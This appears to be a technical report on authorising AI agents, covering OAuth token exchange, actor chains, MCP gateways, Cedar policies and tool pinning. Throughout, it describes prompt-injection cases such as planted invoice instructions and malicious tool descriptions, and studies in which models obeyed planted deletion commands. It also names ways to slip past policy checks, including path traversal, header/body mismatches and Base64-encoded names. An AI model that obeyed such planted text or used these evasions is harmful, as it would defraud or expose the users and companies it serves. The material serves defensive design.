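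The standard lets whoever runs the server decide whether to issue a token with both names and whether to accept requests from programs that have not authenticated. If the server accepts such requests, a thief with one stolen token could trade it for others. Exchanging tokens does not cancel the originals, and cancelling the originals does not automatically cancel the new one, so the assistant's document token can remain valid after Ruth's login ends.

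Implementers disagree on the order of the names. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) follows the standard's pattern but puts the agent in `sub` and the user in `act`. The order matters when a token reaches an older service that ignores `act`. With the standard's order, that service identifies only Ruth, so its log omits the agent. With Red Hat's order, it identifies only the agent and cannot apply Ruth's limits. If a company connected two systems with opposite conventions, each would misread the other's tokens.

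### The intersection rule

Once a service knows both names, it needs a rule for combining their permissions. The usual one is intersection, under which a request succeeds only if every party's permissions cover it. For an agent at work on a task, this gives

*effective authority* = *user's permissions* ∩ *agent's permissions* ∩ *task's permissions*

where ∩ keeps only what appears in all the sets. Red Hat demonstrates the first two terms with five documents. Bob belongs to Finance and Admin and can open three of them himself. An agent with access to Finance and Engineering can open only two for him, the financial report and a public summary, because Finance is the one department they share. An agent with access to every department still can't show Bob a personnel document. The limit does not depend on the model's behaviour, since a policy engine computes the intersection outside it.

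The third term also matters for Ruth. Suppose the assistant can only read the supplier database and can send mail only inside the company.

| Request | Ruth | Assistant | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a November invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read an October invoice | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read a personnel letter | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes | No | No | Refused |
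| Email the supplier list to an outside address | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Email the supplier list to Tom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |

The instruction in white text on the invoice fails here because it requires a message to an outside address. A planted instruction to put every supplier's bank details in Tom's summary would succeed, because the task allows a message to Tom and the rule does not restrict the message's contents.

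The task's permissions are also the hardest to write down. A scope such as `documents:read` can't limit access to November's invoices. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a client ask for more detailed permissions than a scope can hold. InfoQ's *AI Agent Identity and Permission Challenges* reports that the identity company Auth0 also argues for credentials limited to one task. But Red Hat's published rule covers only the user and the agent, and Uber mentions the intent behind a request only as something its tokens could carry later. So task limits are the least developed in practice.

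Now suppose the assistant passes part of the work to another agent, a supplier checker that the purchasing department runs. The checker compares the names on the invoices with the supplier list, and because purchasing staff use it to keep that list up to date, it can change bank details as well as read them. After a second exchange, the token it presents to the supplier database might contain this:

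```json
{
  "sub": "ruth@company.example",
  "aud": "https://suppliers.company.example/mcp",
  "scope": "suppliers:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/supplier-checker",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://company.example/accounts-assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

The nested `act` fields list the chain of actors, with the current actor outermost and earlier ones further in. Under Red Hat's rule, the policy engine allows only actions that everyone in the chain has permission to take. Ruth and the checker are allowed to change bank details, but the assistant is not, so the chain can only read.

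Jones and colleagues specify that a service must base its decision on the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and must treat earlier actors as information only. For example, an invoice might contain the planted line "update this supplier's account number", which the assistant passes on to the checker. If the database ignored `scope` and compared only Ruth's permissions with the checker's, the assistant's read-only limit would be lost at the handover. Both sets of permissions would allow the change, and the fraudulent supplier's payments would be redirected.

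The solution is to narrow the token's permissions during the exchange. The authorisation server has the whole chain when it issues the token, so it can write the result into `scope`, a top-level field that every service must consider. The database then needs no information about the assistant. But the standard permits a narrower token without requiring one, and *AI Identity* points out a practical obstacle in that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes. A company can define its own, so that `suppliers:read` counts as narrower than `suppliers:write` in all its systems. Two companies with separate systems have no common definition for an automatic check to use.

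Many outside services do not accept such tokens. Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) proposes a credential gateway for them. It validates the delegated token, computes the intersection and obtains a short-lived credential of the kind the service expects. That credential can reflect the intersection only as far as the service's own permissions can express it.

### Uber's actor chains

*Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) gives the fullest account of such a system in production, at the transport company Uber. In its opening example, an on-call engineer asks an Oncall Agent about an alert. An Investigation Agent finds that the system is healthy and the alert's threshold is wrong, then hands over to a Monitoring Agent, which proposes a code change to correct the threshold. The change carries the Monitoring Agent's name, and nobody can trace it to the engineer.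 Other services had even less information, often just that a generic service account was calling an interface.

Uber's remedy keeps the engineer's name attached by issuing a new token at every step:

1. Uber's AI platform ties each agent to the workload, or running program, that hosts it, and an agent registry stores the pairing.
2. When the workload runs, it obtains a SPIFFE identity, which proves which program it is but not which agent.
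3. Uber's software development kit (SDK), the library that developers use to write agents, requests a token from a central security token service. It authenticates with the workload's identity and supplies the agent's configuration, the token from the incoming request and the next destination.
4. The token service checks in the registry that this agent may run on this workload, which prevents a program from posing as an agent it does not host.
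5. The token service signs a token for that one destination, with a lifetime of minutes and a list of everyone involved so far.

When the Investigation Agent calls Uber's MCP gateway, the list contains the engineer, the Oncall Agent and the Investigation Agent. The gateway verifies the token before it applies its tool policies, which can depend on both the person and the agent.

Mathew and colleagues based the exchange on RFC 8693 but adapted it to Uber's auditing and performance needs. Their tokens store the chain as a flat list in a custom field, `act_chain`, whereas the standard nests one `act` inside another. This works within Uber, which issues and reads the tokens itself, but an outside service that followed the standard would not recognise the field.

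Thousands of Uber's internal agents use the system. The token service answers at least 99% of exchange requests in under 40 milliseconds, and a graph covering 30 March to 2 April shows the 99th percentile mostly below 10 milliseconds, with occasional spikes towards 40. If Ruth's assistant needed a separate exchange for each of forty invoices, one after another, the exchanges would add 1.6 seconds at 40 milliseconds each, or 0.4 seconds at 10. A language model would take much longer than that to produce forty tool calls, so delay is a weak argument against a token per step, at least for a company with its own token service. Mathew and colleagues' evidence is about delay and practicality, and they give no figures on misuse that the system prevented.

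Uber first considered handling calls between agents in a proxy called agentgateway, outside the agents' own code. It chose the SDK partly because most of its agents already used it, and partly because a proxy can't reliably tell which incoming request led to an outgoing call. For example, if the Investigation Agent makes a call while working for five engineers at once, the proxy can't reliably match that call to one of them. The agent's own program creates and holds that context, so the SDK can attach the right incoming token when it asks for the next one.

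By contrast, Red Hat's demonstration runs a proxy beside the agent service. The proxy exchanges the user's token before the request reaches the service, so developers can bring an agent written in any framework, with no authentication code in it. But the agent service still has to forward the new token to the document service.

Uber's choice has two drawbacks. Agents written before the system existed did not exchange tokens consistently, and one agent that fails to do so breaks the chain for every agent after it. Uber therefore built a standard client that exchanges tokens automatically when agents call each other over the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, and it is moving older agents to the client in phases. Because the exchange happens in the agent's program, Uber must also trust that program. If an attacker took over an Investigation Agent serving five engineers, the registry would stop it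 from posing as another agent, but it could still attach the wrong engineer's token to a request.

Uber's tokens also don't identify the session, though Mathew and colleagues list session identifiers among the fields they could add later. Uber's monitoring dashboard can display the trace of a whole session, but a policy that reads only the token can't distinguish between two runs that the same engineer started through the same agents.

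### Missing links, other companies and absent users

At Uber, everyone relies on one token service to record the actor chain accurately. In the IETF draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observe that RFC 8693 does not define how to preserve and validate a chain across several token exchanges. If the authorisation server left the accounts assistant out of the supplier checker's token, the token's signature would still verify.

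The proposal defines six profiles, which are sets of rules that a token can declare it follows. In three of them, the authorisation server vouches for the chain. In the other three, each actor also signs a proof of its own step, covering the workflow, the earlier steps and the intended destination. The token then carries a commitment, a cryptographic value that depends on every accepted step so far. If someone removed the assistant from the chain, the remaining signatures and the commitment would no longer match. When a token declares one of these profiles, the visible chain becomes binding evidence for access decisions, which reverses the older standard's rule about earlier actors.

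Even a complete chain shows only one path. The assistant could send the supplier list to the checker and another agent at the same time. Both would hold valid tokens, and neither token would show that the other existed. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave investigators to piece together the branches afterwards from the authorisation server's records. A recipient is also added to the chain only when it acts in turn, so a server that receives data and keeps it never appears.

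Chains that cross company boundaries are harder still. Suppose the supplier checker asks an agent at the supplier's own company to confirm an account number. In the draft's scheme, the checker takes its token to the supplier's authorisation server and exchanges it for one that the supplier's systems accept, with the chain intact. This works only if that server already trusts the signature of Ruth's company. *AI Identity* adds that the receiving company usually has no way to check that the sender built the chain legitimately, and that no widely adopted standard lets the two companies match their logs. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), another IETF draft, finds that existing standards do not define a consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token, or to mark whether an actor is a person or an agent.

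Ruth's company may also not want a supplier to learn which internal agents handled the invoice. The draft's six profiles offer three levels of disclosure, each with or without a signature from every actor. The server can show the whole chain, a selected part or just the current actor. A supplier that refuses requests that have passed through a certain kind of agent needs to see that part of the chain, so the two companies have to agree in advance on what each will reveal.

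Some agents run when no user is present. If Ruth schedules the invoice check for two o'clock every morning, she is asleep when it runs. Red Hat's policy engine refuses any agent request without a user in the chain, which is safe but rules out the nightly check. RFC 8693 allows the authorisation server to issue a refresh token for work that continues after the user has left. This keeps Ruth's name in the log, but the credential lasts longer and could remain valid after she leaves the company. Another OAuth-based method asks the user to approve requests by phone. It would not help while Ruth is asleep, and *AI Identity* doubts that it can keep up with the number of requests agents make.

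The remaining option is to let the nightly run act as itself, with permissions for that one job and a named person responsible for it. The case for giving the agent its own identity is strongest here, because no user is asking it for anything and the confused deputy problem mostly disappears, although planted text in an invoice could still mislead it. A company can reasonably use delegation during the day and the agent's own identity at night, provided that the log shows which was used.

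### The state of the standards

The main IETF document is the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, Okta and Zscaler. It explains how to apply existing protocols to agents and defines no new ones. Its successor, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`, comes from the working group on workload identity. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, by one of the original draft's authors, argues that the field has enough standards and that the problem is an "assembly gap". *AI Identity* disagrees, arguing that the gaps are structural and that more engineering will not close them.

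Uber's system supports the view that a single company can assemble a solution from existing parts, since it combines SPIFFE, JSON Web Tokens and an adapted token exchange. It also weakens the survey's claim that no production system can trace a request back through several agents to a person. The survey's case is stronger for longer chains, because RFC 8693 expressly excludes earlier actors from access decisions. Existing parts therefore can't give every service a standard way to apply the intersection rule to the chain. That requires new rules, which Prasad and colleagues and McGuinness have tried to write. The April versions of their drafts had expiry dates of 27 October and 1 November 2026. Every IETF draft lapses after six months unless a new version replaces it, but a company that builds on either draft risks having to rebuild when the fields change.

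NIST is closer to an answer on this question than to a specification. In February, Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. Their paper drew more than 600 responses, and on 27 October NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own accountable identity, separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The agent would therefore carry both its own identity and its user's, though NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle.

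The project is due to end with a practice guide that includes worked implementations. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE's project page, summarises the comments. NCCoE is still accepting comments on a rolling basis and has yet to publish a draft project description. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use for AI.

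## Deciding each request at a gateway

A token that names Ruth, the assistant and session 8841 takes effect only when a program reads it and decides what the session may do. In the gateway design, one program, the gateway, decides this for all of the company's MCP servers. The assistant connects to the gateway as if it were a single MCP server, and the gateway forwards the calls it accepts to the servers behind it.

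### The case for a single gateway

Some companies adopted a gateway after trying to manage without one. In *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026), two of whom give PayPal email addresses, describe a production gateway in front of dozens of MCP servers. Before that, each team chose its own way to authenticate callers. Some servers had no authentication because their builders considered them internal, others shared one static key among all callers, and a few fully implemented OAuth. Finding out which user had called which tool meant matching up incompatible logs from a dozen systems. When an employee left, somebody had to contact every server's team.

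The gateway put the rules, the log and the power to revoke access in one place. When a security review needed a record of what every agent had done for every user in the past month, a single query produced it. A team that adds a server now registers it and includes a shared library that verifies the gateway's tokens. Kumar and colleagues built the system themselves and report no figures on attacks, so their paper is better evidence about administration than about security.

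A gateway also keeps credentials away from agents. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026), a news report, describes an open-source gateway from the company Tuskira. The agent holds only a key for the gateway, which keeps the real credentials in an encrypted store. If planted text made Ruth's assistant print its configuration, a thief would get a key that works only at the gateway and only for what the policy allows.

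The rules also sit outside the agent's code. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the documentation for Amazon's gateway product, states that enforcement is deterministic and does not depend on how the agent was built. A misled model can output any call, but it can't change how the rules apply to that call.

Perhaps the best argument for a gateway is that it can protect servers the company did not write. Zhou and colleagues found that about two in five live remote servers required no credential. A company cannot rewrite every such server, but it can put a gateway that refuses requests by default in front of the ones it runs. This works only if those servers accept connections only from the gateway.

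### A request's path through the gateway

Suppose the assistant wants to read one of Ruth's invoices, `invoices/2026-11/0417.pdf`. A gateway with all the usual functions would handle the request like this:

1. The gateway verifies the token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry, and looks for session 8841 in its list of cancelled sessions. The audience must be the gateway, since the assistant no longer contacts the document server directly.
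2. It reads the user, the agent and the session from the token and looks up Ruth's current role.
3. When the assistant asks which tools exist, the gateway merges the lists from the three servers and leaves out every tool that this session may not use.
4. When the assistant calls a tool, the gateway compares the tool's name and arguments with its policy.
5. If no rule permits the call, the gateway refuses it and returns an error.
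6. If the policy requires approval, the gateway holds the call until a person agrees.
7. The gateway replaces the assistant's token with a credential that the document server accepts.
8. It forwards the call.
9. It inspects the result, and may block or remove parts of it before the assistant receives the rest.
10. It logs the call and the decision, including any refusal.

The check in step 4 is still needed after the tool list is filtered in step 3, because planted text can name a tool that the assistant has never been shown and the model can output a call to it. Tuskira's gateway therefore checks permissions again when the call arrives. Filtering also complicates caching. Since July, Model Context Protocol has required each tool list to specify how long it stays fresh and whether a shared cache may store it. A gateway that filters by user has to mark its lists private, or a cache could send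 Ruth the list meant for a payroll clerk.

Step 6 matters because without it, a destructive tool call often runs without a person's approval. Destructive tools can irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from a sample of 1,000 repositories in the official MCP registry, that 90% of such tools have no confirmation step on the server's side. Of 41 popular open-source hosts and development kits, 32 had no approval step by default. The researchers also tested five low-cost models by planting an instruction in a tool's output to delete a note. One model never obeyed, and the other four deleted the note in 479 of 960 runs. Some servers required the argument `confirm=true`, but the models often supplied it themselves, even when the planted text did not mention it, so confirmation has to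 come from outside the model.

MCP lets a server ask the user a question through a feature called elicitation. The server returns the question, the client shows it to the user, and the client repeats the call with the answer. A gateway could use elicitation because it acts as a server towards the client. But only 6 of the 32 hosts without an approval step show such questions by default, so a gateway needs its own channel, such as an approval page, or has to refuse the call.

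Asking for approval more often also means interrupting users over harmless calls. Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools with 25 applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs ran with no enforced approval. If every application prompted unless a tool's server had marked it read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. But the share of cases in which the user also gets a prompt for a harmless tool would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%, and Ruth would probably start approving without reading. A gateway can ask less often because it can read each call's arguments. It could let a message to Tom through and ask only about a new recipient.

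Step 7 can turn the gateway into a confused deputy. Suppose the supplier database accepts only a shared service account, and the gateway holds its key. If the gateway attached the key to every call, everyone who could reach the tool would get all of that account's privileges. Kumar and colleagues therefore have the gateway check that the user may use the account before it attaches the key, and record both the user's and the account's identities. The gateway's own keys need similar care. Pogorelec warns that a Tuskira key works with any permission profile the caller names unless an administrator has bound the key to one. A thief with an unbound key could request the widest profile.

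For step 9, the NSA recommends treating every tool result as untrusted input and filtering it by length, forbidden keywords and application-specific rules. It cautions that security proxies that understand MCP are still maturing. In AWS's gateway, ordinary policy conditions can read only the tool's input, and only the separate guardrails feature can use the tool's output.

For step 10, the NSA recommends logging the exact arguments, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of each result. The hash lets an investigator confirm which version of an invoice the assistant received without keeping a copy in the log. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which the gateway refuses any action it cannot record. This would prevent an attacker from hiding calls by disabling the log, but a log outage would stop every agent. Logs can also become a target. Tuskira's demonstration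 set-up stores up to a mebibyte of text from each model request and response, including any confidential material in the prompts.

### A policy for the invoice check

Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS. As AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains, each rule either permits or forbids something. It names a principal (who is asking), an action (here, a tool call) and a resource, and it can add conditions. AWS's example lets a user called John process refunds under $500. A policy for Ruth's run could look like this, where `like` matches a pattern and `*` stands for any text:

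```
// Rules for this run only
permit (principal == Session::"8841",
        action == Action::"documents__read", resource)
when { context.input.path like "invoices/2026-11/*" };

permit (principal == Session::"8841",
        action == Action::"suppliers__lookup", resource);

permit (principal == Session::"8841",
        action == Action::"mail__send", resource)
when { context.input.to == "tom@company.example" };

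// Rule for every run of the accounts assistant
forbid (principal in Agent::"accounts-assistant",
        action == Action::"mail__send", resource)
unless { context.input.to like "*@company.example" };
```

The first three rules are the task's permissions, which the platform could create from a template when the run starts and delete when it ends. The last rule is one of the agent's own limits. The rules don't include Ruth's permissions because the document server can apply those from the delegated token. AWS's gateway has fixed types of principal, so a rule there would check the session as a tag on the user.

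Cedar denies every request that no rule permits, and a matching `forbid` overrides any `permit`. The table shows how the policy decides four calls. The last column shows the outcome under a simple role rule that lets anyone in the accounts department use the tools for reading documents and sending mail.

| Call | Rule that decides | Result | Role rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read `invoices/2026-11/0417.pdf` | First `permit` matches | Allowed | Allowed |
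| Read `personnel/hughes.pdf` | No `permit` matches | Refused | Allowed |
| Send to `tom@company.example` | Third `permit` matches, `forbid` does not | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send to `billing@brightwell.example` | No `permit` matches, and `forbid` does | Refused | Allowed |

The policy denies any request it does not mention, so nobody had to anticipate that an agent might open personnel letters. The `forbid` rule also protects against later mistakes. If an administrator permitted all mail for a new task, the assistant still could not write to Brightwell.

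A role rule needs only the user's identity and the name of the tool. An attribute rule adds facts about the user, the agent or the circumstances, such as the session number or the time of day. An argument rule tests what the call would do, and it is the only kind that can distinguish the two reads in the table. Kumar and colleagues deliberately keep most of these checks out of their gateway, which checks whether a person may reach a tool and leaves decisions about particular records to the system that holds them. That would stop the assistant from reading the personnel letter, which Ruth may not read, but not from sending the email to Brightwell, because Ruth may write to outsiders.

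Rules about arguments take more work to write, and small errors in them matter. The path `invoices/2026-11/../../personnel/hughes.pdf` fits the pattern in the first rule, but a file system would treat each `..` as a step up one directory and open the personnel letter. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) argues that a check must examine the resource as the system resolves it. The `forbid` rule has a similar weakness. If the mail server accepts several addresses in one string, an outsider's address followed by Tom's would end in `@company.example` and avoid the prohibition. The third rule would still block that request because it requires an exact match. The policy also cannot limit the assistant to one message, because it evaluates each call separately. The gateway would have to count messages or delete the rule after its first use.

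Tools also name their arguments differently, so a rule about `path` does nothing for a tool whose equivalent argument is `file`. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a system in which a language model classifies each tool's arguments in advance. The gateway then converts the arguments of each call to a common form and tests them against limits. But a call to an unclassified tool skips the conversion and counts as outside the policy, so a new tool escapes the limits until somebody classifies it, whereas Cedar would refuse it by default. A tool that accepts a database query as free text is also much harder to restrict than one that looks up a supplier by name, because the policy engine would have to interpret the query.

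AWS made its policy engine generally available in March 2026. Administrators can write rules in plain English, which the service converts to Cedar. Someone still has to check the Cedar rules, because the engine enforces them even if they don't match what the administrator meant.

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* reports two further limits from its experiments with permissions for individual calls. Strict permissions can block legitimate variation, for example if a colleague had filed a November invoice under October. They also cannot detect sensitive content in an ordinary argument to an approved destination, such as suppliers' bank details in the message to Tom. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) proposes checking content as well as identity. In its example, the gate stops a new support ticket because the text contains a social security number, even though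 the user is allowed to create tickets. A similar check could look for bank account numbers in the assistant's mail, though it would also stop some messages that need them.

### Deciding from the headers

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the part of the standard that covers remote servers, defines the headers that have held the method and the tool's name since July. In a request to delete an invoice, they would look like this:

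```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: documents__delete
```

The body repeats the method and name given in the headers and adds the arguments. The gateway still has to decrypt the connection, because TLS encrypts headers and body together, but it can refuse this call without reading the body. The session's token is also in a header, so the gateway can apply a role-based rule using the headers alone. It can also limit how often a session uses one tool, or send requests for tool lists to a cache.

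A gateway normally has to read the request body to apply rules about arguments. However, a server's author can mark particular arguments, such as a region or a customer number, for the client to copy into separate headers whose names begin with `Mcp-Param-`. The document server could have the invoice's folder copied into a header this way. The server's author decides which arguments to mark, not the company that runs the gateway. The Model Context Protocol project also advises against marking arguments that contain passwords, tokens or personal data, because every intermediary on the route can read the headers.

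The header and body must agree. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the client could put `documents__read` in the header and `documents__delete` in the body, and a gateway that reads only the header would let the deletion through. Every server that processes the body must compare the two and reject mismatches with error code -32020. A gateway that renames tools, for instance by adding the prefix `documents__`, must change both the header and the body, or the server will reject legitimate requests.

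The rule protects the gateway only if the server follows it. Servers that implement older versions of MCP do not make the comparison, so the standard advises gateways that enforce policy from headers to reject requests with an older version number or none. Clients may also send a tool's name in Base64, a way of writing arbitrary data in plain characters. The server decodes the name before the comparison, but a gateway that searches the raw header for `documents__delete` would miss the encoded form. The standard requires intermediaries that inspect these values to decode them. A list of permitted names is also safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the gateway then refuses any name it does not recognise.

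The project's design document also warns against trusting header values in security decisions, because a model or a malicious client may have influenced them. A gateway can still safely refuse a request based on its headers alone, since a client that misstates them only gets its own request refused. Before allowing a consequential call, the gateway should read the body or be sure that the server checks the headers against it.

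### Pinning tool definitions

Whoever wrote the invoice policy assumed that the tools would stay the same, but a server can change a tool's description or arguments at any time. The malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration replaced a harmless description with a harmful one. Pinning guards against such changes. When an administrator approves a tool, the gateway stores a hash of its definition, which consists mainly of its name, description and arguments. The gateway recomputes the hash whenever the server sends its tool list, and if the hash has changed, it withholds the tool until somebody approves the new version.

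*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) attributes the problem to users in effect consenting to a tool's name, which lets a server keep the name and change everything else. Package managers solved a similar problem by pinning the hash of the code they install. The paper also recommends tying each name to the server that registered it. Otherwise a malicious server could offer its own `read_file` and receive calls meant for a trusted tool. Pinning cannot help if the administrator approved a harmful description, which can happen when invisible Unicode characters hide an instruction from the administrator but not from the model.

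Honest servers also change their tools. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, which runs commands on a user's computer. One release added an argument that selects the shell, the program that interprets a command. All old calls still worked, but a rule about which commands were permitted in one shell no longer controlled what could run. Ruth's mail server could cause a similar problem by adding a `bcc` argument. A message to Tom with an outsider in `bcc` would satisfy every rule in her policy, because the rules test only `to`. A gateway that pins definitions would withhold the mail tool until somebody had reviewed the change.

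Ameur and colleagues compared 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers and found 580 changes to tools' arguments that left all old calls valid. Of these, 412 allowed new values or fields. At least 76 added or widened an argument that determines what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the action runs. Most of the serious cases came from a few servers, so the study does not show how common such changes are in general. None of the six client products whose behaviour they could determine asked the user to approve a tool again when its arguments widened. The documentation for two others, Claude Desktop and Cursor, did not make clear whether they do.

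The main drawback of pinning is the number of approvals it requires. Over the same releases, pinning the full definition would have produced 2,004 requests for re-approval, and pinning the arguments alone 1,197. Ameur and colleagues' own rule, which requires re-approval only when a new version may accept something the old one did not, would have produced 645. But it ignores changes to descriptions, where attackers plant instructions. Changes to the description or title alone accounted for 807 of the 2,004 requests, so a gateway that combined this rule with pinned descriptions would still produce about 1,450 requests or more. A gateway makes this more manageable because one administrator can answer for all two hundred users.

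Pinning also cannot detect a change to a server's code that leaves its definition the same. In the staged attacks by Ameur and colleagues, such a change defeated every rule they tried, including full pinning.

### Showing agents fewer tools

The choice of which tools to show an agent affects its work as well as its security. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven gateways in their default configurations on 524 tasks. Of these, 450 came from simulated customer-service, finance and travel systems and were split equally into three groups: ordinary tasks, tasks where the user's own prompt contained the attack, and tasks where the attack came through a tool's definition or data the tool returned, as with the white text on the invoice. The researchers then padded the agents' tool lists with up to 1,500 irrelevant tools drawn from a pool of 11,118 real definitions.

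Four of the gateways are "flattened", meaning they show the agent every tool at once. The other three are "hierarchical" and show it a few search tools for finding the rest. The table gives the average for each design with GPT-5.4, the stronger of the two OpenAI models tested, running in OpenAI's Agents SDK.

| Measure | Flattened | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed, no irrelevant tools | 87.2% | 85.1% |
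| Ordinary tasks completed, 1,500 irrelevant tools | 83.3% | 85.6% |
| Attack success, attack in the user's prompt | 44.2% | 44.7% |
| Attack success, attack through tools or their data | 47.2% | 30.9% |
| Tokens per turn, no irrelevant tools | 8,300 | 9,100 |
| Tokens per turn, 1,500 irrelevant tools | 233,300 | 12,600 |
| Time per task, no irrelevant tools | 20.8 s | 30.1 s |
| Time per task, 1,500 irrelevant tools | 64.1 s | 38.7 s |

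The gateways differ most clearly in token use. A flattened gateway puts every tool definition into the model's input on every turn, so its token use rises with the number of tools. With few tools it is faster, because the agent does not have to search. The differences in task success are small. The researchers ran each of the 150 tasks once per gateway, so a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks.

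The gap in attacks through tools is larger, at about 24 tasks in 150, and nearly all of it comes from malicious tool definitions. An agent that looks up only the tools it needs is less likely to read a malicious one. Attacks through returned data and attacks in the user's prompt each succeeded about equally often under both designs. Among the hierarchical gateways, malicious definitions succeeded about 20% of the time with Bifrost and 41% with Enkrypt. Bifrost shortens tool descriptions, which can cut off the planted text.

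With the weaker GPT-5.1 in the same SDK, attacks through tools and data succeeded 19.6% of the time with the hierarchical gateways and 60.5% with the flattened ones. But the agent completed only 47.5% of ordinary tasks with the hierarchical gateways, compared with 75.3% with the flattened ones. With Enkrypt, it often skipped the search and called tools that did not exist, and it completed 23.3% of tasks. An agent that cannot do its own task usually cannot do the attacker's either, so low attack success is weak evidence of safety unless the agent can still complete ordinary tasks.

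Zheng and colleagues varied which tools agents could see but did not test access policies. GPT-5.4's best result against attacks through tools and data, 21.3% with Bifrost, is far too high for a company to rely on. Ruth's policy would reduce her run's list to three tools, few enough to show all at once without much overhead, and would exclude definitions from servers that her task does not need. This should give her run the speed of a short flattened list and less exposure to malicious definitions, but the benchmark did not test it.

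### The design against NIST's tenets

Rose and colleagues note that older US government programmes enforced mostly static policies at large "choke points", because the technology of the time allowed little else. A gateway is also a choke point, but its policy can differ for every session and call. The table compares the design so far, including session identities and delegated tokens, with Rose and colleagues' seven tenets of zero trust.

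| NIST tenet | Part of the design that addresses it | How fully |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Treat every data source and service as a resource | The policy covers each tool of each registered server | Partly: the document store behind a server has no rules of its own at the gateway |
| 2. Secure all communication | TLS on both sides of the gateway, and a token with every request | Largely: the gateway itself can read all the traffic |
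| 3. Grant access per session, with least privilege | Session identities, short-lived tokens for one audience, and rules for the task | Partly: somebody still has to turn each task into rules |
| 4. Decide by dynamic policy | Rules about the user, agent, session and arguments | Partly: rules like Ruth's ignore the session's earlier behaviour |
| 5. Monitor the security of all assets | Attestation when a program starts, and pinned tool definitions | Weakly: neither detects a server whose code changes behind the same definition |
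| 6. Authenticate and authorise before access, and keep doing so | A token check and a policy decision for every call | Fully, but only for calls that pass through the gateway |
| 7. Collect information and use it to improve security | One log of identities, arguments and decisions | Partly: the gateway collects the information, but staff have to act on it |

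## Checking at every service instead of at one gateway

In the gateway design, the document server accepts a call because the gateway forwarded it. Michael Schwartz, who founded and runs the access-management company Gluu, objected to this at an MCP conference in New York in April 2026. According to Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through*, he said people tend to treat zero trust as something to enforce at a gateway, because a gateway is a chokepoint. But this implies trusting all traffic beyond the gateway, which he called "sort of the definition of what zero trust seeks to avoid".

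Companies used to make the same assumption about their firewalls. If an attacker takes over the mail server behind Ruth's gateway, and the document server answers any machine on that side, the attacker can read the personnel letters without going through the gateway. Rose and colleagues wanted the trusted zone behind an enforcement point to be as small as possible, and one gateway in front of dozens of servers makes that zone large.

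### A policy engine in each service

Schwartz proposes embedding a policy engine, which he calls a "Governor Module", with every service. In a company, the document store, the supplier database and the mail system would each apply rules to every request and log their decisions. He took the name from Martha Wells's *Murderbot* books, in which a governor module monitors a security robot and punishes it for breaking the rules.

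A service often has information that a gateway lacks. Schwartz's example is data covered by agreements between organisations. Suppose a partner company shared some prices in the supplier database on condition that only purchasing staff see them. The gateway receives a call to look up a supplier by name, but nothing in the call shows that this supplier's row contains restricted prices. The database detects this when it reads the row. The path `invoices/2026-11/../../personnel/hughes.pdf` raises the same problem, because the gateway has only the text of the request, while the document store resolves the path to the file it is about to open.

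A policy engine in each service also limits the effect of a mistake. If an administrator writes one gateway rule too broadly and the services make no checks of their own, a request that should be refused gets through. With a second check at the database, both rules would have to be wrong for that to happen.

The drawback is that the company has to run many engines instead of one. Schwartz accepts that each would produce its own decision log, and that people would need "more operational leverage" to use all the data. Rules in different services could also become inconsistent. He recommends Cedar partly because its syntax is "analyzable", so software can work out whether a set of rules ever permits a certain kind of request. This would help a company write its rules centrally and distribute them to the services, which would make decisions locally. Schwartz has a commercial interest in the argument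 because Gluu sells access-management software, but the argument follows closely from NIST's definition.

### What a shared credential hides

A policy engine in the supplier database can apply Ruth's permissions only if the request identifies her as the user it is for. Many gateways remove this information. Suppose the database receives all the gateway's requests from one account, `mcp-gateway`. That account needs every permission that any user needs through the gateway, including permission to change bank details, which purchasing staff do. If a faulty gateway rule lets Ruth's assistant request such a change, the database makes it. As with a shared API key, her name does not appear in the database's log, so an investigator has to find the matching entry in the gateway's log. The administrator also cannot block her without blocking the gateway's other users.

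Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) describes a similar loss earlier in the request's path. In MCP's use of OAuth, the host application holds the credential, so two hundred agents behind one host share one client identity. When agents call other agents, the server also has no record of who started the chain, a problem Uber solved with its actor chains.

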